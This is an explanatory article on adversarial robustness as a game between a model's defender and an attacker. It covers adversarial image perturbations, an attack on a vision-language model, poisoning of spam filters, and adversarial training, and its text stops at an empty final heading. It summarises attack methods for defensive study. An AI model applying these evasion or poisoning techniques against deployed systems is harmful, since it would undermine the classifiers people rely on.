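# Adversarial robustness as a game between a defender and an attacker: the single-attack case

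## Adversarial examples and the vocabulary of the game

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a trained machine-learning model to keep answering correctly when someone alters its inputs to cause errors. Researchers have studied it mostly in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed list of categories, where changes too faint for a person to notice can turn a right answer into a wrong one. They often make the idea exact by describing it as a game between a defender, who builds the model, and an attacker, who alters its inputs. In the single-attack case, both know in advance which alterations the attacker may make, for instance that no color value in an image may change by more than about 3 percent of its range.

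### Classifiers, data and loss

A classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck." The usual way to build one is supervised learning, in which a training algorithm receives many inputs with their correct labels and adjusts the classifier's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until its predictions fit those labels well. Modern image classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters.

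Two collections of labeled images, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, recur throughout the research. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, holds 60,000 color images in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The files store whole numbers from 0 to 255, which researchers usually divide by 255 so that every value lies between 0 and 1. ImageNet has larger photographs and, in its usual version, 1,000 classes. Some of these are obscure, such as the dhole, an Asian wild dog that Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says people are not especially good at recognizing.

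Theory treats each pair of an input and its correct label, (x, y), as a random draw from a data distribution, which gives every possible pair a probability. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs, so researchers use a data set as a sample from it. The standard assumption is that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. If that holds, performance on the test images is a fair estimate of performance on future ones.

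A loss function measures performance by giving each prediction a number that is higher for worse answers. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Its average is the error rate. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust and ordinary classifiers, uses an ordinary CIFAR-10 model with 99.44 percent accuracy as a reference. That model's average 0-1 loss is 0.0056, or 56 mistakes in 10,000 test images.

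Training algorithms need a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss. A tiny adjustment of the parameters usually leaves every predicted label unchanged, so the 0-1 loss stays constant and doesn't indicate which way to adjust them. The common substitute is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, which changes with even tiny adjustments. Goodfellow advises training with whatever loss is convenient but scoring the game with a direct measure of performance such as the error rate.

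### Small changes, large errors

The best-known adversarial example began as a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took an ImageNet picture that the network GoogLeNet classified correctly and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. They chose the direction of each shift, up or down, to increase the loss. *Convolutional neural networks*, a radiology overview that reprints the images, reports that the network's answer changed from "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence to "gibbon" with 99.3 percent, although a person sees no difference. The 0-1 loss rose from 0 to 1, and cross-entropy rose from 0.55 to at least 4.96, because "panda" had at most 0.7 percent of the probability left.

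Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a mostly arithmetic explanation for why such a small change is enough. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n input values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who moves every value by ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, moves the sum by ε × m × n. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image and an ε of 8/255, the sum moves by about 96 times the average weight, although each value moves by only about 3 percent of its range. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. Shifting each pixel by 0.25, on a scale where ink is 1 and blank paper is 0, raised the error rate to 99 percent, though people can still read such digits easily.

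According to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), two teams, one including Christian Szegedy and the other Battista Biggio, independently discovered in 2013 how to generate such inputs using gradients, which measure how a classifier's output changes with each input value. The panda paper introduced a method that needed much less computation in December 2014. Attacks on spam filters predate all of this work.

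Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write up Szegedy's results, concedes that the field has no standard definition of it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses the term narrowly, for an input that someone has deliberately altered, that remains close to the original, and that the classifier gets wrong. Goodfellow prefers to count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a natural one and whether or not it works. If only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100 percent by definition, and no defense could improve it. The single-attack game combines parts of both definitions, since the attacker must start from a real input and stay close to it but may fail.

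The weakness has persisted through many generations of models. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) attacked Qwen3-VL, a current model that answers questions about pictures, without changing any pixel value by more than 4/255. In 38 percent of their trials, the model named an object from a different picture, answered "yes" when asked whether that object was present, and answered "no" when asked about the real one.

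### Measuring the size of a change

Staying "near" an input requires a measure of distance. If δ is the list of changes to an image's values, two measures dominate:

- The ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.
- The ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank two changes in opposite orders. Moving all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is an ℓ∞ change of 0.031, but its ℓ2 size is √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust models, uses the limits that had become customary: 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 for ℓ∞ on ImageNet. Each CIFAR-10 limit allows some changes that the other forbids.

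| Change to a CIFAR-10 image | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | Within ℓ∞ limit of 8/255? | Within ℓ2 limit of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | Yes | No |
| All 3,072 values by 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 | Yes | Yes |
| A single value by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | No | Yes |

The main purpose of these limits is to keep the correct answer fixed, not to guarantee that the change is invisible. Croce and colleagues explain that the customary limits are small enough for the true label to stay the same, so a researcher can score millions of altered images without asking a person to label each one again. Goodfellow would be willing to test on every possible image, however strange, if someone could supply the labels.

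On that criterion, Goodfellow considers ℓ2 a poor measure for pictures, and his evidence comes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Among the digits he compared, one 4 and one 9 were only 2.83 apart in ℓ2 distance. Random speckle of up to 0.3 per pixel left a 4 perfectly legible but moved it 4.8, farther than the distance between those two different digits. The ℓ∞ distances were in the sensible order, with 0.3 for the speckle and 0.76 for the closest pair of different digits, because an attacker under an ℓ∞ limit cannot concentrate the whole change on the few pixels that make up a pen stroke. He adds that the right measure depends on the task. For a detector of malicious software, pixel-style distances mean little, and the sensible restriction is that the altered program must still do what it did before.

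### What the attacker can touch and know

In a poisoning attack, as NIST uses the term, the attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing, or tampers with the model's parameters. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters only the inputs to a model already in use. Adversarial examples are used in evasion attacks. The single-attack game also covers evasion, so the attacker cannot change the defender's training data or the finished model.

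An attacker's knowledge is separate from its reach. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe the outputs. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the type of network but not its parameters.

Few companies publish everything about their systems, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) defends the assumption of white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system must remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. A defender may keep a small secret that is easy to replace, such as an encryption key or random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but the method itself must be treated as public. A defense that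 withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, while the reverse does not follow. Secrecy is also weak protection because adversarial examples often transfer between models. An attacker can train a substitute model, find images that fool it and send those to the real target.

### Players, strategies and equilibrium

Game theory studies situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. The participants are called players, and a strategy is a player's complete plan of action. In a simplified soccer penalty kick, for example, the kicker aims at the left or right side of the goal, the goalkeeper dives to one side, and the kicker scores if and only if they choose different sides.

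A best response is the strategy that gives a player the best result against a given strategy of the opponent. If the keeper always dives to the left side, the kicker's best response is to aim right. The penalty kick is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. No pair of fixed sides is a Nash equilibrium, because either the kicker or the keeper would always gain by switching. If both choose sides by tossing a coin, half the kicks go in, and neither can do better as long as the other keeps tossing. A plan to choose at random is called a randomized strategy, or mixed strategy.

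In adversarial robustness, the defender's strategy is a way of producing and running a model, and the attacker's strategy is a way of altering inputs. Once the model is fixed, the attacker's best response is to choose, for each input, the permitted alteration that causes the largest loss. The game is zero-sum if the attacker wants errors of any kind and the defender wants none. Goodfellow warns that real contests are often different. For example, a burglar trying to get past a face-recognition lock needs the system to mistake him for someone who is allowed in. If it mistakes him for another stranger, the defender's system has made an error, but the burglar gains nothing. An attack that aims at one particular wrong answer is called a targeted attack, and one that accepts any wrong answer is called an untargeted attack.

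### Why robustness needs a game

The error rate on test images measures how often a model fails when no one is trying to make it fail. An attacker has no reason to draw inputs independently from the training distribution. Goodfellow points out that someone who finds one of the 56 images that an excellent CIFAR-10 model gets wrong can send that image every time. Random testing is also bad at finding rare failures. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it.

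The claim "no opponent can make this model fail" isn't useful until someone says what the opponent may do. If the attacker may do anything, the claim is false for every classifier, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog or corrupt the model's parameters. If the limits are vague, the claim can't be refuted, because the defender can declare each successful attack out of bounds afterward. Carlini and colleagues call a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities a threat model, and they regard most robustness claims made without one as either unfalsifiable or trivially false. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) expresses the same elements as a game, which specifies what each player can do and what the defender must achieve to win.

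Readers can easily infer too much from a robustness claim, even one that states its limits. Jung and Szyller give the example of 90 percent accuracy under ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255. This figure is an average, so it does not show which inputs are easiest to attack or how little change they need. One new adversarial example does not refute it, because it already allows for failures on a tenth of the inputs. A proof that no permitted change can alter the prediction for a particular image is a much stronger kind of claim, which a single counterexample would refute.

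The game is unusually easy to specify for small changes to images. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this case with attacks on chatbots, where researchers have no formal definition of a "harmful" answer and no natural limit on what an attacker may type. For images, researchers had a clear goal, a limit such as 8/255 and a simple score, but they still regard the problem as largely unsolved.

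## The five steps of the game and their origin in spam-filter security

Dai and colleagues (2024) define the single-attack game in five steps. They adapted it from a game that Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) described in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview of attacks on spam filters and network monitors. The older game has four steps and no rule for who wins. Unlike the 2024 game, it also lets the attacker tamper with the training data.

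### The definition

Let X be the set of all possible inputs, Y the set of labels, and ℋ the set of models that the defender might end up with, for example all neural networks. An arrow shows the type of a function, that is, what it takes and what it returns. A classifier, for example, has type X → Y. The letter 𝒟 stands for the data distribution. The game then runs as follows:

1. The defender chooses a defense algorithm A, which takes a training data set and returns a model in ℋ. The defender already knows the attack space T: X → 2^X when making this choice. Here 2^X is the collection of all subsets of X, so T gives each input x its own set T(x) of permitted altered inputs.
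2. The attacker chooses an attack procedure P̃: X × Y × ℋ → X. The procedure takes an input, its correct label and a model, and it returns an altered input from T(x). The attacker may use information about A when choosing it.
3. Before deployment, the defender runs A on the training data D_train and obtains the model M = A(D_train).
4. After deployment, the defender measures how M performs on P̃(x, y, M) for test pairs (x, y) from 𝒟. A loss function ℓ: Y × Y → ℝ takes the predicted label and the correct label and returns a number.
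5. The defender wins if, with high probability, M meets both of these conditions:
   - clean error: E[ℓ(M(x), y)] ≤ δ_c
   - robust error: E[ℓ(M(P̃(x, y, M)), y)] ≤ δ_r

The symbol E means the average over pairs (x, y) from 𝒟. With the 0-1 loss, both averages are error rates, so a δ_c of 0.05 lets the defender get up to 5 percent of unaltered inputs wrong. The robust error is the error under the procedure P̃ that the attacker chose, which may not be the worst possible attack.

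The types clarify a few points that the wording leaves open. Dai and colleagues call the output of P̃ a perturbation, which suggests a list of changes, but by its type it is a complete altered input. On CIFAR-10 it would be another list of 3,072 values. P̃ also receives the correct label y, so the attacker never has to guess it. This is realistic for a spammer, who knows that the message is spam. T depends on x alone, so the attacker has the same options whichever model the defender trains. Because ℓ compares two labels, the 0-1 loss fits the definition, but cross-entropy strictly does not, since it needs the probability that the model gave to the correct label.

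The notation is loose in places. In the formulas for the two errors, Dai and colleagues write h for the model that they call M in the other steps. Their text requires each error to be "less than" its threshold, but their formulas use ≤, and this difference decides one verdict below. They also don't explain what "with high probability" refers to. Both errors are averages over the whole distribution, so they don't depend on which test sample is drawn. The chance most likely comes from training, because a different sample of training data, or different random choices inside A, would have produced a different M.

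*Position Paper* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same article, says that the defender chooses A and the attacker chooses P̃. Neither chooses T, which has to be fixed before the first step. In research, whoever runs the comparison usually sets it, as when the maintainers of a benchmark set a limit of 8/255 for every entry.

### The attacker answers a finished model

In the single-attack game, the attacker in effect moves second, even though it commits to P̃ in step 2 and the model M does not exist until step 3. Committing early does not put the attacker at a disadvantage, because P̃ is a function with M as one of its inputs. The attacker therefore commits to a way of responding to any model that the defender might produce. Similarly, a goalkeeper with fast enough reflexes could announce before the penalty kick a plan to dive to whichever side the ball goes, and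 would still dive after the kick.

The defender therefore gains nothing from an unpredictable training run. Neural network training usually starts from random parameters, so even the defender cannot predict which M will result, but P̃ receives that M as an input. The defender would be better off if the attack procedure had type X × Y → X, because the attacker would have to choose every altered input without seeing the model. This weaker attacker resembles one who prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model and hopes they transfer to the real one.

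A black-box attacker can play the game as defined. The attacker's procedure also depends on M, but only through M's outputs. Information about A can help even an attacker who has all of M's parameters. For instance, an attacker who knows that the defender blurs every image before classifying it can design a search that allows for the blurring.

### One attack space, many search methods

The name "single attack" invites a misunderstanding. Programmers often call a particular piece of search code an attack, but Dai and colleagues reserve the word for the ideal attack, which picks the worst permitted input:

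P(x, y, M) = argmax over x′ in T(x) of ℓ(M(x′), y)

The argmax is the x′ that makes the loss largest. The formula does not specify a search method. For a given model and loss function, the ideal attack depends only on T, so "single attack" means a single attack space.

Dai and colleagues describe an attack space by a type and a strength. Their standard example has type ℓ2 and strength 0.5:

T(x) = {x′ : ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ 0.5}

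An attacker who runs twenty different search programs inside that ball and submits the most damaging result each time is still playing the single-attack game, but with a stronger P̃. So a defense that withstands a long list of named attacks may have faced only one attack in this sense. An attack with a radius of 0.6 falls outside the single-attack game, even if the attacker runs only one program.

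### A round with two features

A toy spam filter can illustrate a full round of the game. The filter uses two yes-or-no features of each message, and each feature points to either "spam" or "legitimate." Feature 1 depends on information that mail servers add in transit. It matches the correct label 95 percent of the time, and the attacker cannot change it. Feature 2 depends on the message's wording and matches the correct label 99 percent of the time, but the attacker can flip it. The set T(x) therefore has two members for each message x: the original message and the same message with feature 2 flipped.

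An ordinary training algorithm would choose feature 2 because it best predicts the training labels. The resulting model, M, has a clean error of 1 percent. The attacker's procedure then checks whether M classifies a message correctly. If it does, the procedure flips feature 2, which flips M's answer; otherwise, it leaves the message unchanged. M is then wrong about every message, so its robust error is 100 percent under this procedure, which is also the ideal attack in so small an attack space. The procedure needs the correct label y to check M's answer. A procedure that always flipped feature 2 would reach only 99 percent error, because it would correct M's answer on the 1 percent of messages that M had misclassified.

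A defender who takes T into account can choose an algorithm that ignores whatever the attacker can alter. The model then relies on feature 1, which the attacker cannot alter, so its clean error and robust error are both 5 percent.

| Model | Clean error | Robust error | Verdict at δ_c = 5%, δ_r = 10% | Verdict at δ_c = 2%, δ_r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses feature 1 | 5% | 5% | Defender wins | Defender loses on clean error |
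| Uses feature 2 | 1% | 100% | Defender loses on robust error | Defender loses on robust error |

At thresholds of 5 and 10 percent, the defender wins with feature 1, but only because the formulas use ≤, since a clean error of exactly 5 percent would fail a strict "less than." If the clean threshold drops to 2 percent, the defender loses with the same model whatever the attacker does, because the filter makes too many mistakes on ordinary mail.

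Suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common and that the two features err independently. One way to combine the features is to trust feature 1 when it points to spam and feature 2 otherwise. On ordinary mail, this filter misclassifies 5 percent of the half that feature 1 marks as spam and 1 percent of the other half. Its overall error rate is 3 percent, above the threshold of 2 percent. Under attack, it misclassifies 5 percent of the first half and all of the other half. Its overall error rate is then 52.5 percent, above the threshold of 10 percent.

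For each value of feature 1, a filter either ignores feature 2 or depends on it. Where it depends on feature 2, the attacker can make it wrong about every message, which amounts to half or all of the mail. To keep the robust error under 10 percent, the filter must therefore ignore feature 2 entirely, but then its clean error is at least 5 percent. No fixed rule wins at these thresholds, so the defender loses whichever algorithm it chooses.

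### From intrusion detectors to spam filters

The line of work that led to the 2011 game began with a classification of attacks. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, took as their running example an intrusion detector, a program that labels network events as normal or as intrusions. They sorted attacks on such a program along three axes:

- Influence. A causative attack changes the training data. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for weaknesses, for example by probing the detector.
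- Specificity. A targeted attack aims at one data point or a small set of them. An indiscriminate attack aims at a broad class, such as any intrusion that the detector will miss.
- Security violation. An integrity attack gets an intrusion past the detector as normal traffic. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

Causative attacks correspond to what NIST now calls poisoning, and exploratory attacks correspond largely to evasion. "Targeted" refers here to the attacker's choice of input, whereas in work on image classifiers it refers to the choice of wrong answer.

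In 2006, Barreno and colleagues called game theory a promising direction and mentioned a game-theoretic model that Dalvi and colleagues had published in 2004, but they did not yet describe a game themselves. They worked out one causative attack in detail, against a detector that accepts as normal everything within a fixed distance R of the average of its past data and retrains on whatever it accepts. An attacker who wants the detector to accept some distant point can plant data at the boundary, so that each round of retraining moves the average a little closer to that point.

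They showed that moving the average by D times R takes at least e^(D−1) planted points, even if the attacker supplies all the data and has unlimited time. A shift of five times R needs at least 55 points, and a shift of ten times R needs at least 8,104. The calculation measures the attacker's effort but doesn't address how the defender should choose a detector to use against such an attacker.

That choice became the first move in a later article, *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), which the journal received in April 2008. The article kept the three axes and illustrated them with a spam filter. In its causative integrity attack, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message with the same words in a different order. A filter that only counts words learns to treat them as innocent. In its causative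 availability attack, the spammer mixes ordinary words into spam so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail.

The exploratory integrity attack is the one most similar to an adversarial example. The spammer disguises a message that the filter would block, for instance by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms. Several researchers had already studied a similar trick in 2004 and 2005, in which the spammer adds words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. In the exploratory availability attack, the attacker sends a mass of spam with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills up with bounced messages, vacation replies and angry complaints. These messages are not spam, so the filter doesn't misclassify anything, and the attack has no counterpart in the single-attack game.

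### The exploratory and causative games

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues described two games, one for each kind of influence. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a procedure H for turning data into a classifier, and the attacker chooses a procedure A_E for producing test data. The rest is mechanical:

1. The defender's procedure receives a training set X from a fixed distribution and produces the classifier f = H(X).
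2. The attacker's procedure produces a new distribution of test data, P_E = A_E(X, f).
3. The players draw an evaluation set E from P_E and add up the total cost, which is the sum of C(x, f(x), y) over all pairs (x, y) in E.

The causative game differs in that the attacker also chooses a procedure A_T, which determines the distribution of the training data.

This attacker also effectively moves second, because A_E takes the finished classifier f as an input. Barreno and colleagues let the application determine how much of X and f the attacker sees. At most, the attacker knows both completely. Otherwise, the attacker may know only part of the training data, or may have to learn about f by querying it.

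The cost function C assigns a number to every combination of input, predicted label and correct label. For simplicity, Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses, which makes the game roughly zero-sum. The costs also distinguish the types of attack. High costs fall on spam that gets through in an integrity attack, on legitimate mail that is blocked in an availability attack, and on a few particular messages in a targeted attack.

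Nelson (2010), in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, a Berkeley dissertation, kept the structure of these games and renamed the attacker's procedures A(train) and A(eval). Huang and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2010 article, used the new names in a single game that covers both cases:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm H.
2. The attacker chooses the procedures A(train) and A(eval), potentially with knowledge of H.
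3. The defender trains a classifier f on data that A(train) has contaminated.
4. The players obtain test data that A(eval) has contaminated and compare the prediction f(x) with the correct label y for each data point.

In an exploratory attack, the attacker does not use A(train), and only the contamination of the test data remains.

Huang and colleagues introduce the subject with a common comparison between security and chess. A chess player needs a good strategy but must also anticipate how the opponent will respond to it, and so must the defender. The 2011 game otherwise has little in common with chess. Chess players take turns dozens of times and can recover from a surprise, whereas each player in the 2011 game makes one choice. The defender goes first and cannot reply to the attacker, so the defender must anticipate the attacker's response when choosing H.

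How well the attacker can respond depends on what the attacker knows. Huang and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle in advising designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They are more willing to assume that some of the training data is secret, because many organizations already protect their users' data. An attacker who knew the algorithm, the features and all of the data could reconstruct the classifier exactly, but Huang and colleagues warn that assuming such an attacker may be too pessimistic. Dai and colleagues make this pessimistic assumption in their game, where P̃ receives M itself.

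On whether the attacker sees the finished classifier, the 2024 game is closer to the 2010 article than to the source it acknowledges. Huang and colleagues write A(eval) without inputs, so their four steps leave this unclear. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues had written A_E(X, f), which shows that the attacker sees the classifier f.

### What changed between the versions

| | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Barreno and colleagues, 2010 | Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Dai and colleagues, 2024 |
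|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Classification of attacks, no game | Two games, exploratory and causative | One game in four steps | One game in five steps |
| Defender's choice | None | Learning procedure H | Learning algorithm H | Defense algorithm A, with knowledge of T |
| Attacker's choice | None | A_E, plus A_T in the causative game | A(train) and A(eval) | Attack procedure P̃ |
| Is the trained model a written input of the attack on test data? | No game | Yes | No | Yes |
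| Attacks on training data | Included | Included in the causative game | Included | Excluded |
| Limits on the attacker's changes | Not part of the classification | Depend on the application | Two models of corruption, outside the four steps | Attack space T, known to both players |
| Result | None | Total cost | Comparison of predictions with labels | Win or loss by two thresholds |

The notation differs between these papers. In 2010 and 2011, A stands for the attacker's procedures and H for the defender's learning algorithm, while Dai and colleagues use A for the defender's algorithm and ℋ for the set of models. The symbol A_T is the attacker's way of corrupting the training data in the 2010 article, but the defense algorithm for the attack space T in the full notation of the 2024 definition.

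The biggest loss is the attack on training data, which the Berkeley researchers found the more compelling subject. Much of their experimental work concerned SpamBayes, a filter that scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. In a dictionary attack, the attacker sends messages that contain an enormous range of ordinary words. Once the filter has been trained on these messages as spam, it counts ordinary words as evidence that later messages are spam. Nelson started with 10,000 training messages and found that 101 attack messages, about 1 percent of the total, were enough to make the filter unusable.

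The defenses against such attacks are different too. Huang and colleagues describe one that trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably worse. It rejected every message from the dictionary attacks. In a trial without an attack, it lowered the share of legitimate mail classified correctly from 98 to 95 percent but raised the share of spam caught from 80 to 87 percent. This kind of defense doesn't help the toy filter that relies on feature 2, because that filter's training data was sound.

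The attacker also has less freedom at test time in the 2024 game than in the exploratory game of 2010. In the 2010 game, A_E produces a distribution, so the attacker can write new messages from scratch and decide how often each kind appears. In the 2024 game, P̃ must start from an input x drawn from 𝒟 and stay within T(x). This rules out Goodfellow's attacker, who finds one image that the model gets wrong and sends it every time, which the 2010 game allows.

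Dai and colleagues added a rule for winning and an attack space that both players know. The total cost from 2010 lets a defender compare two algorithms but not judge whether either is good enough. Suppose the toy filter receives 1,000 attacked messages and each mistake has a cost of 1. The expected total is 1,000 for the model that uses feature 2 and 50 for the model that uses feature 1. Feature 1 is clearly better, but the total doesn't show whether 50 mistakes are acceptable. Huang and colleagues only compare predictions with labels, so the two thresholds do not come from their 2011 paper, even though Dai and colleagues present their game as an adaptation of it.

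The separate test on unaltered inputs is also new. In the older games, the evaluation set may contain ordinary mail alongside the attacker's messages, but the players score all of it together. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues in the Berkeley group remarked that changes that make an algorithm more robust to worst-case attacks generally make it less effective on average, but they did not include this tradeoff in the game itself.

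The new scoring is less flexible in one respect, because the loss ℓ compares only two labels, while the cost C(x, f(x), y) also depends on the input x. The cost can reflect that one particular email matters far more than the rest. The loss can penalize missed spam more than blocked legitimate mail, but it penalizes all missed spam equally. The 2024 game therefore has no natural way to express a targeted attack in the 2006 sense.

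### Forerunners of the attack space

Nelson regards learning against an unlimited adversary as futile and describes two ways of limiting one, which Huang and colleagues adopted:

- In the insertion model, the attacker controls a small number of data points and can make them anything at all. A spammer can write any message but can send only so many, so the natural measure of an attack is the number of messages it takes.
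- In the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data points, but only to a limited degree. The natural measure is the total size of the changes.

Huang and colleagues used the alteration model for a monitor that watches traffic volume in a computer network. Each data point covers a period of time, so an attacker cannot insert new points but can alter existing ones by adding junk traffic. An attacker who could see only the traffic at the point of entry raised average traffic by 10 percent while the monitor was training, which increased the share of later attacks that the monitor missed from 3.67 to 28 percent.

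An attack space T such as the ℓ2 ball descends from the alteration model, but it limits the change to each input separately. The alteration model limits the total change, so an attacker may use nearly all of it on a single data point. Under T, an attacker cannot transfer unused change from one image to another. This makes the ideal attack much simpler to describe, because the attacker can treat each input as a separate problem.

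Huang and colleagues also consider limits on how much an attacker can change each feature. A spammer has complete control over the text of an email, less control over its route and arrival time, and none over the information that mail servers add along the way. Similarly, in the toy filter, the attacker can flip one feature but not the other. An attack space T(x) can express such limits by leaving out every message in which a protected feature has changed.

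A limit on which classes the attacker can alter is harder to express, because T depends on x and not on the label y, so it cannot impose the limit directly. Huang and colleagues assume that an attacker from outside the system can create, and so manipulate, only malicious data. In the 2024 game, P̃ may alter every input. If half of the toy filter's mail is spam and the attacker can alter only the spam, the model that uses feature 2 gets all of the spam wrong but only 1 percent of the legitimate mail. Its robust error is then 50.5 percent instead of 100.

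An early version of the idea of staying close to an original input appears in a search problem that Lowd and Meek posed in 2005. A spammer whose message the filter blocks wants to get it through with the smallest change, while sending as few test messages as possible. Nelson, Huang and others extended the problem to changes measured by ℓp distances, which include ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The spammer looks for the smallest change that succeeds, whereas the attacker in the single-attack game looks for the greatest loss, with T limiting the size of the change.

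Huang and colleagues doubted that real attackers need to find the best version of a message. A spammer can stop searching at any version that evades the filter and is still good enough to send. The set of good enough versions of a message x is very nearly what Dai and colleagues call T(x), except that T(x) has a sharp boundary. Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010 that a spammer who disguises an advertisement more heavily may sell less with it. In the 2024 game, the attacker loses nothing by choosing any version inside T(x) and cannot choose one outside it.

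## The defender's move: choosing a defense algorithm

The defender of the toy spam filter won by ignoring the one feature the attacker could alter. The defender of an image classifier can't do this, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ limit can alter every value in the image. The defender instead has to make the model less sensitive to small changes in general, during training or each time it classifies an image.

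Dai and colleagues therefore split the defense algorithm into two parts:

A = A_test ∘ A_train

The circle means that A_train runs first, taking the training data and returning a model. A_test then takes that model and returns another one, usually the same model with some added processing. For example, a defender who blurs every image before classifying it puts the blur into A_test. If the defender does nothing special at test time, A_test is the identity function, which returns the model unchanged. Dai and colleagues argue that the split covers all existing defenses, since each acts in training, at test time or both.

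The M that P̃ receives is A's full output, including the wrapper. So a researcher who attacks the bare network but scores the blurred one is testing a weaker attacker than the game allows.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training does all its work in A_train. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its goal as a min-max problem. With θ for the model's parameters and L for the training loss, it reads:

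min over θ of E[ max over x′ in T(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

The maximum represents the ideal attack on one example, as measured by the training loss. The E averages the result over the data, and the minimum is the defender's choice of parameters. The defender's knowledge of T determines which changes the maximum considers. A defender who expects changes of up to 8/255 therefore solves a different problem from one who expects changes of up to 4/255, and ends up with a different model.

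Nobody can solve either half exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm alternates between them. One training step on CIFAR-10, with the settings of 2017 and pixel values from 0 to 255, goes as follows:

1. Draw a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack the batch. For each image, start at a random point in T(x) and run projected gradient descent (PGD), a search that repeatedly nudges the pixel values to raise the loss and pulls back any value that leaves T(x). Mądry and colleagues used seven nudges of 2, with a total limit of 8.
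3. Compute the current model's loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Adjust the parameters slightly to lower that loss, then discard the altered images and draw the next batch.

The altered images must be regenerated at every step because they target the current model, which keeps changing. Step 4 treats these images as fixed, even though the attacker would respond to the new parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum, but neither condition holds here. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on attacked training images fell steadily, which does not prove that the process converges to the best robust model.

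The attack in step 2 also has to be strong enough. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, a University of Pennsylvania dissertation, Robey (2024) trained one network against the fast gradient sign method, the one-step attack from the panda paper. After training, the network correctly classified 94 percent of images altered by that attack but only 75 percent of unaltered images. Against a ten-step PGD search with the same limit, its accuracy was 1.5 percent. Mądry and colleagues had seen the same failure and attributed it to the narrow range of images that a one-step attack produces, which a network can learn to recognize. The defender has then prepared for one particular P̃, while T still contains many worse inputs.

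The network's size also affects how well training against PGD works. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks this way, some gave the same answer to every image. A network with layers ten times as wide reached 87.3 percent accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 45.8 percent under a 20-step PGD search, which is a robust error of 54.2 percent under that search. Ordinary training gave the same network 95.2 percent accuracy on unaltered images, so training against PGD raised its clean error from 4.8 to 12.7 percent.

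Those were strong results in 2017. *VanillaBench* counts 98 robust models, published from 2018 to 2024, in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for the 8/255 limit. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the top model was still the one from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It classifies 74 percent of images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods. But with the ten-step attack now common in training, each iteration takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

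### Randomized smoothing

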